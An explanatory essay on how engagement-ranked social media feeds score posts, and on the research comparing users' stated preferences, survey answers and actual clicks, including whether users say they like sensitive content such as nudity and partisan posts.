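# Stated preferences, user surveys and sensitive content in engagement-ranked feeds

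## How does an engagement-ranked feed work, and where can a user's stated wishes enter it?

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, X or a similar service. Early feeds were chronological, showing the newest posts from the accounts a user followed. Most large platforms now sort the list mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means an action a user takes on a post, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Software estimates how likely each user is to take each action on each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top.

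Critics object that people click on many things they do not want more of, and a common proposal is to ask users what they want. Platforms already do some of this through short surveys, settings and "show less" buttons. But when asked, many users say they like, or choose to keep, the nudity, hostility and partisan posts that platforms would rather show less of. In terms borrowed from economics, a user's revealed preference is what an observer infers from their behaviour, and their stated preference is what they say they want in a survey, a setting or a written request.

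### From candidate posts to a ranked list

Meta describes the process on Facebook in four steps. The software first gathers every new post from the user's friends, followed Pages and joined Groups, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. It then analyzes thousands of signals about each post, such as how often the user interacts with that friend or how many people have already liked the post. More than 100 models use these signals to predict what the user will do. Finally, the software combines the predictions into one "relevance score" per post and sorts the posts by score. After sorting, Facebook adds recommended posts from strangers, then advertisements. X includes strangers' posts before ranking. It draws candidates from both the accounts the user follows and a global pool, and a single model ranks them together.

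The score is, at its core, a weighted sum. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a day-long workshop whose 18 participants represented seven large platforms and several research institutions. They describe the usual formula as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments on top. For one user and one post it looks like this:

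ranking score = w(click) × P(click) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight that sets how much the action counts, and in the simple version it is the same for every post.

The table below shows three posts with invented numbers. The weights are 1 for a click, 5 for a comment and 10 for a share. The political quarrel scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.00 and ranks first, followed by the clickbait headline and then the bicycle repair guide.

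| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | P(share) | Engagement score | P("worth my time") | Score with survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Clickbait headline | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

Suppose the platform asks some users, about some posts, "Was this post worth your time?" and trains a model on the replies. The predicted survey score is the model's estimate of how a user would answer when they haven't been asked. If the platform adds this score to the sum with a weight of 1, the repair guide moves from last place to first and the clickbait drops to the bottom.

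The ranking depends heavily on the survey weight. The guide overtakes the clickbait once the weight passes about 0.29, but it overtakes the quarrel only above 0.8. A platform could therefore say truthfully that it uses surveys in ranking and still put the quarrel on top. The ranking also depends on the user. For someone who enjoys political fights, the model might predict 0.90 for the quarrel, which would raise its score to 1.90 and widen its lead.

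Real weights are occasionally public. Social Media Today reported an August 2026 reading of X's source code by the journalist Truman Dickerson, which gave weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability of that action, so a 1% chance that the user will tap "not interested" cancels an 86% chance of a like. X's formula therefore already gives a large weight to one kind of stated preference. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick read the early December code as giving −55.72 to "not interested" and 0.708 to a like. If both readings are right, the penalty has grown since August but has shrunk slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times a like's weight to about 79 times.

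### Who answers, how often, and with what bias

Engagement concerns a single item, while retention is whether users keep coming back to the platform, which companies usually measure as daily or monthly active users. Cunningham and colleagues explain that predicted clicks are part of the ranking formula, while daily users and revenue are typical company-wide goals. Platforms want to know which weights in the formula maximise long-term retention, but this is a hard statistical problem that the industry has no agreed method for solving.

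Engagement data is plentiful because every active user produces it constantly without being asked. However, it overrepresents some people. A small fraction of users often accounts for most of the actions, and organised groups can game the totals. Engagement data is also hard to interpret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes clicks, likes, comments and watch time as ambiguous. For example, people comment both on posts they like and on posts they dislike.

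An item-level survey asks a user about one particular post or video. The platform typically picks users and posts at random and asks about a tiny share of what people see, so the heaviest users do not dominate as they do in the click data, though users still choose whether to answer. The main weakness is wording. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post angers them often produces significantly different results from asking whether it would anger other people. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube at one time offered "not good", "good" and then three grades of superlative, presumably to spread the answers out. Because there are so few answers, a platform has to extrapolate from them to everybody else before it can use them in ranking.

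A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience or attitude rather than a particular item. Meta ran one across Facebook and Instagram that asked people whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys reach a sample of users occasionally and rely on memory, but they can capture experiences that no classifier detects. Because an answer about the whole week doesn't provide a direct score for any one post, these surveys are better suited to deciding whether to launch a ranking change. Even then, most ranking changes affect reported satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect.

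A user control is a setting or button that changes what the user sees later, such as "not interested", a topic filter, a block or a sensitive-content setting. Anyone can use controls at any time, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users do, and they are self-selected, so in practice controls are less representative than a sample survey. Some of these users also act strategically, for instance by reporting an opponent's posts in the hope that fewer people will see them.

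These signals enter a feed at different points. On Facebook, according to Meta, tapping "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and of posts like it. Facebook also predicts how likely a user is to want more or less from a person or Page, and how likely they are to find a post worth their time. Meta sorts its models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The "more or less" prediction is in the top group, and the "worth your time" prediction is in the middle group with the prediction that the user will comment.

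The categories overlap. Platforms have used "see less" for both survey questions and buttons. Cunningham and colleagues count an upvote as engagement, while the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists it as an ambiguous stated preference.

### The platform decides what is sensitive

Sensitive content is material that a platform allows but would rather show less of, such as nudity, bad language, violence, hostility or strong partisanship. It differs from low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, which draws clicks but usually disappoints the people who click. Users may want the sensitive content they see, for example when they follow a foul-mouthed comedian.

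Facebook's models predict whether a post is "problematic" and push it down the feed if so. Meta, rather than the user, defines this category in its guidelines. Users can adjust how strongly these posts are demoted with a setting called "Reduce", but it covers all "problematic or low quality" content together. A user who hates spam but does not mind swearing cannot use it to demote only spam.

Platform labels can also differ from users' experience. Cunningham and colleagues note that classifiers for harassment do not necessarily capture what people experience as harassment. The classifiers make errors, platforms and users define the word differently, and much depends on context the software lacks, such as how the two people know each other. A classifier may also flag a post as hostile when the viewer regards it as fair comment.

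### Why platforms keep ranking by engagement

People use an engagement-ranked feed more than a chronological one. Several platforms at the 2023–24 workshop reported long-running experiments in which users on chronological feeds spent substantially less time and came back less often, and these effects lasted for months or years. The public figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected show the same pattern. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving consenting users to chronological feeds in 2020 reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to a 2022 paper.

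Short tests would have missed much of this. In an earlier Facebook experiment in 2018, time spent was down only 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users can take around a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test measures about 15% of it.

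These experiments compare whole feed designs, so the 20% does not isolate the value of predicting clicks. The ordinary feeds ranked posts on many terms besides predicted engagement, including quality, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The experiments also measured only the effects on viewers, not on the people who make the posts. In the 2020 study, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook.

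The figures also reflect the platforms as they were in 2020. By 2025, friends' content made up only 17% of time spent on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, according to findings in the US government's antitrust case against Meta, summarised in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Recommended videos from strangers now take up most of the rest. Limiting a feed to followed accounts would therefore remove far more of what people watch than it did in 2020. I expect the loss to be larger today, but no public experiment on either platform settles the question.

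Later studies, all centred on X, found smaller effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The difference may arise because users keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so posts from those accounts still appear in their chronological feed. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average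 of 1.5 per user, though engagement rose in about a third of the runs.

Replacing the default ranking does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users over six months. Most of the rankings favoured posts that might bridge political divides, and none was chronological. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

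Short-term engagement can even be a poor guide to later engagement. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues consider such reversals rare in general but list changes to content quality among the exceptions. A team that judges its work by a two-week test would miss a reversal that takes months.

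### The case for asking

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray granted that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. He also pointed out that no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. But he objected that a click does not show what the person thought after reading the article or watching the video. Platforms can find out by asking some people, then predict everyone else's answers with the same technology that predicts their clicks.

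In a November 2025 antitrust ruling, a US judge gave more weight to users' behaviour than to their stated wishes. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, the judge wrote that whatever users might say they desire, they seem to be drawn to unconnected videos picked for them, and that Meta was giving its customers what they want. Pixel Envy replied that the redacted text leaves it unclear whether Meta's experiments measured anything beyond the amount of use. Advocates of stated preferences would instead rely on what users say, expecting this to correct what engagement gets wrong.

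## Why do people say they want one thing and click on another?

Suppose a woman says in a survey that she wants fewer political quarrels in her feed, then opens three that evening. She may have clicked on impulse and regretted it. She may have chosen her survey answer because it sounded respectable, or misjudged her own taste. Or both the answer and the clicks may reflect what she wants, if she prefers fewer quarrels overall but was curious about these three.

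How a platform should respond depends on why a user's survey answers differ from her clicks. If she clicked on impulse, her answers deserve more weight than her clicks. If she misreported what she wants, her clicks are the better guide. If both are accurate, the platform should show her some quarrels but limit the number. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between stated preferences and engagement on Twitter, but finding a gap does not show which explanation is correct.

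### Impulse against reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the impulse explanation into a mathematical model. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want a refill or may hope the host takes it away, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl. Similarly, the platform in their model wants to make users happy but sees only what they do.

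The model divides the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. A session then runs as follows:

1. The user looks at a post. While they are still interested, a post is worth v̄ to system 2 on average. It also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
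2. After each post, the user stays interested with probability q. Otherwise they are done, and any further posts bring them nothing but still cost W each.
3. With probability p, the post appeals to system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next one without deciding to. Only when this doesn't happen can system 2 choose to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average, the user spends 1/(1 − q) posts being interested, and then p/(1 − p) posts scrolling after they have had enough. This gives two formulas:

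expected posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform. The table below uses v̄ = 2 and W = 1, so each post the user still wants has a net value of 1.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
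| Interest lasts longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Posts are more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Most moreish feed the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Longer-lasting interest and greater moreishness each lengthen the session from five posts to eight. A platform that measured only session length would count them as equal successes, though the first raised the user's net value to 8 and the second cut it to 2. If the platform kept making its posts more moreish, sessions would grow to ten posts, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who abruptly delete their accounts. They prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

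Moreishness isn't always harmful, because posts that are hard to put down are often better posts. Suppose v̄ in the same example rises with moreishness, from 2 to 2 + p. Net value now rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length rises throughout, from 5 posts to more than 14. A platform that maximised engagement would therefore help its users at first and harm them later, and it couldn't tell from session lengths when the change came.

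Even when people aren't acting on impulse, engagement can be a misleading measure of what they want. A long series of instructional videos may hold people's interest for an hour when one short video would have taught them the same thing.

Because session length alone cannot separate these cases, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how worthwhile it was, and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. They prove that if interest tends to outlast impulse (q greater than p), longer sessions are worth more, at least beyond a certain length, and that if impulse tends to outlast interest, longer sessions are eventually worth less. A platform that sees value rise with length and then fall can conclude that its posts are valuable but also very moreish, and might help people to stop. This takes far fewer answers than ranking by survey, because the platform is assessing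 the whole feed and does not need a score for every post.

However, the warning can come very late. In the moreish feed in the table, a one-post session is worth 1 on average, an eight-post session about 1.7 and a twenty-post session about 5.2. Longer sessions look better even though impulse has already taken away three of the user's original five units of value. The pattern reverses only when p passes 0.8, by which point four of the five units are gone and the user is close to quitting. A platform whose longest sessions are also its best rated should therefore be only slightly reassured.

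Asking people how long they wanted to stay measures moreishness more directly. In the example, the user wanted five posts and looked at eight, so the measure is the three extra posts. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regret over extra posts, because someone who never opens the app has no such regret. Also, in the version where moreish posts are also better, the best possible feed still includes about 1.2 unwanted posts per session.

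### Do people choose differently when rushed?

The model rests on the assumption that quick choices differ from considered ones. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this for one bias, the tendency to favour people from one's own group. In the first laboratory experiment, 981 people in the US each picked four films from a set of 42 that strangers had supposedly recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggest a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slow clock.

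People chose a film recommended by an outsider about 18% of the time. When the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, this rose by 3.1 percentage points among rushed participants and by 1.4 points among unhurried ones. A second experiment with 753 white men did not repeat the result. The own-group preference was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when unhurried, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers also trained ranking algorithms on the choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured own-group recommenders by about three places in the list, compared with one or two for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. They explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. But only the first experiment gives direct evidence that hurry changes people's choices.

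The team then examined real Facebook accounts. In the US, 662 users shared their screens on a video call and rated friends' posts near the top of their News Feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Posts by friends of their own race got similar ratings to posts by other friends. Yet Facebook ranked the own-race posts 1.19 places higher than other posts the user had rated equally. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

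Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. They expected this, because 300 users in a separate survey reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The contrast with the feed fits the impulse explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the two lists differ in more than how quickly people respond to them. The feed ranks posts by people the user already knows, while People You May Know ranks people the user might want to add.

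### When the answers are at fault

Survey answers depend on the question, which is a problem for the impulse explanation because it treats a considered answer as the truth. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often produce significantly different replies. A person can enjoy a video of a street fight and still think the world would be better off without it. Researchers often use indirect questions because people may be reluctant to admit something about themselves. But the answers may be honest opinions about other people, which are of little use in deciding what to show the user who gave them.

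Platforms also have some power over the result because they choose the wording. Several companies have tried different questions until they found ones whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could use the same method to find an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

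Rating scales cause a different problem because answers crowd at 4 and 5. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this partly to questions such as "worth your time", which most posts easily satisfy. Answers to such a question can identify posts that people regret seeing, but they reveal little about which of two acceptable posts people would prefer. If, hypothetically, quarrels averaged 4.3 and repair guides 4.5, a platform would have to decide how much engagement to give up for a difference of 0.2.

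People may also give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This bias should mostly lead people to understate how much they enjoy sensitive content such as nudity or insults. Users' answers are therefore more credible when they say they like such posts than when they say they don't.

Agan and colleagues considered whether the Facebook users in their study had hidden a preference for their own race. When they asked 50 participants what the study was about, none mentioned race, and a user would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts to fake even-handed ratings. Both points are persuasive. The researchers also argue that People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, showed no bias, and that people had no obvious reason to misreport for posts but not for suggested friends. This is less convincing because users rated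 how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was, which gave them little reason to misreport.

People may misjudge their own taste even when they answer honestly. *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023) describes a film recommender that let users choose how much weight to give variety. Users then picked films that were less varied than their settings implied, and the lists they were shown explained only part of the gap. The researchers suspect that users overstated their taste for variety. However, a person might sensibly want a varied list to choose from and still pick a familiar kind of film most evenings.

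### Wanting a feed and wanting a post

The ranking score described earlier rates each post on its own. Suppose a user wants two political quarrels in every ten posts, but is twice as likely to click on a quarrel as on anything else. If ten quarrels are available, sorting by predicted clicks puts all ten at the top, even though the user has neither lost self-control nor misled anyone. Asking about single posts may not solve the problem, since the user could truthfully say that each quarrel, taken alone, was worth a look.

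Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked young American adults about single posts and whole feeds. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts. Four came from better sources: a trusted news outlet, a fact-checker and two science pages. The other four came from an untrustworthy outlet, a conspiracy page and two hyper-partisan pages, one from each side. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Using coins avoids the crowding of ratings at 4 and 5, because giving more to one post leaves less for the others.

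Participants gave significantly more coins to the better sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The final sample was only 20 people, aged 19 to 24, and Kim and colleagues had screened out four others who showed no gap between their coins and their engagement. Of the 38 eligible people, 34 had shown a gap, but the test was easy to pass. A person had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality type of post and later gave that type no more than one coin. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so even someone who spread them as evenly as possible would give six of the posts a single coin each.

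The mock feed and the coin task also differed in both speed and the question asked, and either difference could explain the gap. In the mock feed, a timer and an instruction to react instinctively encouraged impulsive choices. The coin task had no such pressure and asked people about an ideal feed.

In interviews about a week later, the same 20 people each built a news feed out of 15 posts for one of three invented characters, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled a ranking by likes and shares even less than a random order did. Eleven participants said that accuracy should guide the feed, and five mentioned entertainment. Kim and colleagues used invented characters to reduce social desirability bias, but this also changed the question from what participants want to what someone else should see.

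The interviews support the idea that people judge a feed as a whole. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get "constantly bombarded with one kind of content", a reason based on the mix of posts rather than on either post alone. Four participants' feeds, however, looked much like an engagement ranking. Two of these participants deliberately thought like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but chose attention-grabbing ones because they didn't know which outlets were reliable.

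### Telling the explanations apart

One test is to slow people down. Their behaviour should move towards their stated wishes if impulse causes the gap, and stay the same if misreporting does. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest trying this on a live platform by adding prompts to take a break to the feed. In their model, a user who is still interested carries on, while one who is only hooked tends to leave. Real interruptions are also annoying, so some people will leave for that reason alone. Comparing types of content helps separate the two reasons for leaving. If autoplay, which removes a natural stopping point, increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip probably does more to make people want to keep watching.

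A platform can also track how often people come back. In the model, the reflective side of the user decides whether to open the app, so longer sessions combined with fewer visits suggest that moreishness is rising. Growing use of voluntary break reminders would also suggest this. But effects on visits can build up slowly, so a two-week experiment could easily detect the longer sessions but not the drop in visits.

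Agan and colleagues propose comparing fast actions with slow ones. A platform could survey people about how much thought they give to each action, then check whether the thoughtful actions match what they say they want more closely. If they do, automatic behaviour probably accounts for part of the gap. Comments complicate the comparison, because people also take time to write angry replies to posts they dislike.

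Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) come closest to separating the explanations with an experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles, and trained a model to predict each answer. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by the actual model, by the ideal model or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. In one typical case, the actual model favoured a paternity scandal and the ideal model favoured personal finance tips.

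People accepted 52% of the "actual" recommendations and 40% of the "ideal" ones. Everyone then read their recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, and rated the experience on seven-point scales:

| Rating after reading | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

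People enjoyed the tempting articles more, which suggests they hadn't chosen them on impulse alone. The worthy articles left them feeling better off, which suggests their ideals weren't empty talk. The results fit best with the view that the two kinds of preference track different benefits, enjoyment and usefulness. Some doubt remains, because people may have said that an article on personal finance made them better off partly because it seemed the respectable answer. Both models learned from survey answers, so the results also show that the same person can give conflicting stated preferences when one word in the question changes.

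### Why neither measure is the true preference

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is the real one, and count everything the impulsive self enjoys as worthless unless the reflective self values it too. Agan and colleagues likewise call considered choices "preferences" for convenience, and say that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states from their behaviour, not merely predict what they will do next.

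*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) presents a model in which an item's lasting value and its immediate temptation affect both whether people choose it and how they rate it afterwards. The researchers assume only that ratings give more weight to lasting value than choices do. Suppose a documentary scores 0.9 for value and 0.2 for temptation, and a quarrel scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user who gives value 30% of the weight when clicking will pick the quarrel, by 0.72 to 0.41. If the same user gives value 60% of the weight when answering a survey, the documentary wins by 0.62 to 0.54. At 50%, the quarrel would win the survey too, so the survey would not correct the user's choice.

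The model also explains why a platform can't simply recommend whatever people say they value: people may ignore it or leave for something more tempting elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues apply this mainly to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, because on a scrolling feed people take in most posts as soon as they appear. As an example, they describe how one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That person eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

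## Do users say they like sensitive content?

If people clicked on nudity, insults and partisan attacks purely on impulse, they would disown those posts when a survey asked about them. Tom Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, says that they often don't. Cunningham worked on content moderation and company strategy at Facebook and Twitter, according to the Integrity Institute's *Resident Fellow* profile, and resigned from Twitter in November 2022. His essay, which dates from 2023, makes six observations about internet platforms:

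1. They rank posts mainly by the predicted probability of engagement.
2. Ranking this way increases retention, which company leaders value far more than engagement itself.
3. The most engaging posts are often of low quality, such as clickbait, spam and misinformation. Platforms can raise retention further by predicting quality as well as engagement.
4. Sensitive content is often engaging too, but it typically attracts users instead of repelling them.
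5. Users often like sensitive content. Platforms have run many experiments that ask people directly, with mixed results, and the fairly positive answers have often disappointed them.
6. Platforms don't want sensitive content, but they don't want to be seen removing it either. They prefer to demote it indirectly and to justify their decisions by what users want or by retention.

These observations explain why a platform would care about preference surveys. A company that wants to show less clickbait can argue that clickbait drives users away, but it can't argue this about nudity if nudity brings users back. It could still say that users don't want nudity, but according to Cunningham, users often wouldn't agree.

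His category is very broad. Glide Publishing Platform, a software company that discussed the essay in July 2023, quotes him as including nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and "hyper-partisan politics, etc". People could easily enjoy some of these and dislike others.

### How much evidence is public?

There is little public evidence that users say they like sensitive content. Cunningham's published summary is testimony from someone who was well placed to know, but it can't be checked because it doesn't include a platform, survey question or percentage.

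The workshop paper that he later co-wrote cites no experiment in which users rated nudity, hostility or partisanship favourably, although it sets out to document each of its propositions with public evidence and draws repeatedly on FBArchive, a collection of leaked internal Facebook documents. The closest proposition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is that survey answers usually agree with measures of quality, which is a different claim.

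Companies searched for survey questions whose answers matched their quality measures, which is some circumstantial evidence that users say they like sensitive content. The companies would have had less reason to search if users had readily condemned the posts that platforms wanted to demote. But this evidence is weak on its own, because any survey team tries several wordings.

Two findings in the workshop paper suggest the opposite. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users in 2022 whether they wanted more tweets like the ones in their feeds, answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets than for non-political ones. This gap is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random political tweet would still be rated higher than a random non-political one about 45% of the time. Also, many political tweets are neither hostile nor strongly partisan. The second finding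 is from an internal Facebook analysis in 2020, in which users were less likely to call a post "good for the world", and more likely to call it "bad for the world", if it was among the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach. However, as with the street-fight video, this doesn't necessarily mean they disliked the post.

### Zuckerberg's opposite account

In 2018, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to the line of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018) reported that Facebook would respond by reducing the distribution of this "borderline" content. According to Packt Hub's *Facebook plans to change its algorithm to demote borderline content*, Facebook's research found the same pattern wherever the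 company drew the line. If so, stricter rules would not remove the problem, because posts just inside the new line would become the most engaging.

Zuckerberg's and Cunningham's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Zuckerberg did not say how many people disliked borderline posts and Cunningham did not say that everyone liked sensitive ones. Both accounts could be accurate if, for example, 60% of viewers liked a revealing photo and 40% clicked on it but regretted it.

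They may also have had different posts in mind. Packt Hub named misinformation and hate speech as targets of the new policy. Cunningham classes hate speech as sensitive content but misinformation as low-quality content, which he too expects to disappoint people. Misinformation could therefore make an average over all borderline posts negative, even if viewers were fairly happy with the rest.

Zuckerberg also had a reason to emphasise dislike. He was announcing a demotion, and Cunningham observes that platforms like to justify such decisions by appealing to users' preferences. Zuckerberg's statement may still be true, but the quoted remarks include no survey figures. Both accounts are insiders' summaries of private data, and neither is strong enough evidence to reject the other.

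### What should go viral?

Public surveys seem at first to support Zuckerberg's claim. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, chosen to match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought that divisive posts, moral outrage, negative posts and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but usually didn't. These views were only weakly related to participants' politics or to how much they used social media.

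The survey, however, asked what should spread through society, not what participants enjoyed. Someone who enjoys angry political rants may still not want them to reach millions of people. Also, few people would call a post "divisive" if they agreed with it, so someone could oppose divisive content in general and still want most of the partisan posts in their own feed.

A platform's survey may also reach a different mix of people than a pollster's. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users like hostile posts and each see 40 a month, while the other 70 dislike them and each see 10. The first group accounts for 1,200 of the 1,900 views. If the platform asks about a random sample of those views, 63% of the answers will be favourable, compared with 30% if a pollster asks a random sample of the users. Personalised ranking tends to create this difference, because it sends hostile posts to the people who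 respond to them.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, we might expect heavy users of social media to be noticeably more tolerant of divisive posts, but the survey found only a weak relationship. However, heavy use is a poor measure of exposure to hostility, since many heavy users spend their time on sport or cooking. Differences in the questions probably matter more than differences in the people, though no public study has asked the same users both questions.

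What people share contrasts sharply with their opinions about virality. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were about twice as likely to be shared on Facebook and Twitter as posts about the poster's own side. References to opponents predicted sharing 4.8 times as strongly as negative language did.

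These posts can be shared widely even if most people don't like them. If 2% of viewers share an attack on the other party and 1% share a budget explainer, the attack will get twice as many shares per view, whatever the other 98% think of it. Widely shared content is often not widely liked, which Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) call the "paradox of virality" in *The Psychology of Virality*.

### Why clickbait drives people away and nudity may not

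The difference between low-quality and sensitive content best reconciles these findings. Low-quality content such as clickbait may lead users to return less often if it disappoints them enough times. Sensitive content such as a revealing photo may offend some viewers, but those who wanted to see it get what they expected.

Cunningham's appendix expresses his observations as covariances, which measure whether two properties of posts tend to rise and fall together. One combination looks odd at first. Quality has a zero or negative correlation with engagement, and engagement has a positive correlation with retention, yet promoting quality increases retention. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a post's effect on retention, R, is the sum of an engagement score E and a quality score Q. Each score has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.3.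 Then:

R = E + Q

cov(R, E) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

cov(R, Q) = −0.3 + 1 = 0.7

Engagement (E) and quality (Q) are both positively correlated with retention, even though they are negatively correlated with each other. Two further traits, clickbait and nudity, also have a variance of 1 each. The covariance of each of these traits with retention is its correlation with E plus its correlation with Q.

| Trait | Correlation with engagement | Correlation with quality | Covariance with retention |
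|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Nudity | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A model that predicts only clicks would promote the clickbait and the nudity equally. Over time, the platform would lose users because of the clickbait and gain some because of the nudity.

Facebook has tested this for clickbait by giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The largest changes came from switching off the terms for clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. This change of direction matters more here than the size of the later drop, which Cunningham and colleagues don't report and which could be small.

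YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos suggests the same thing, since it reduced watch time at first but not after three months. This example is less clear, because a tabloid-style video might be low-quality, sensitive or both. Some viewers surely want videos about celebrity scandals and enjoy them.

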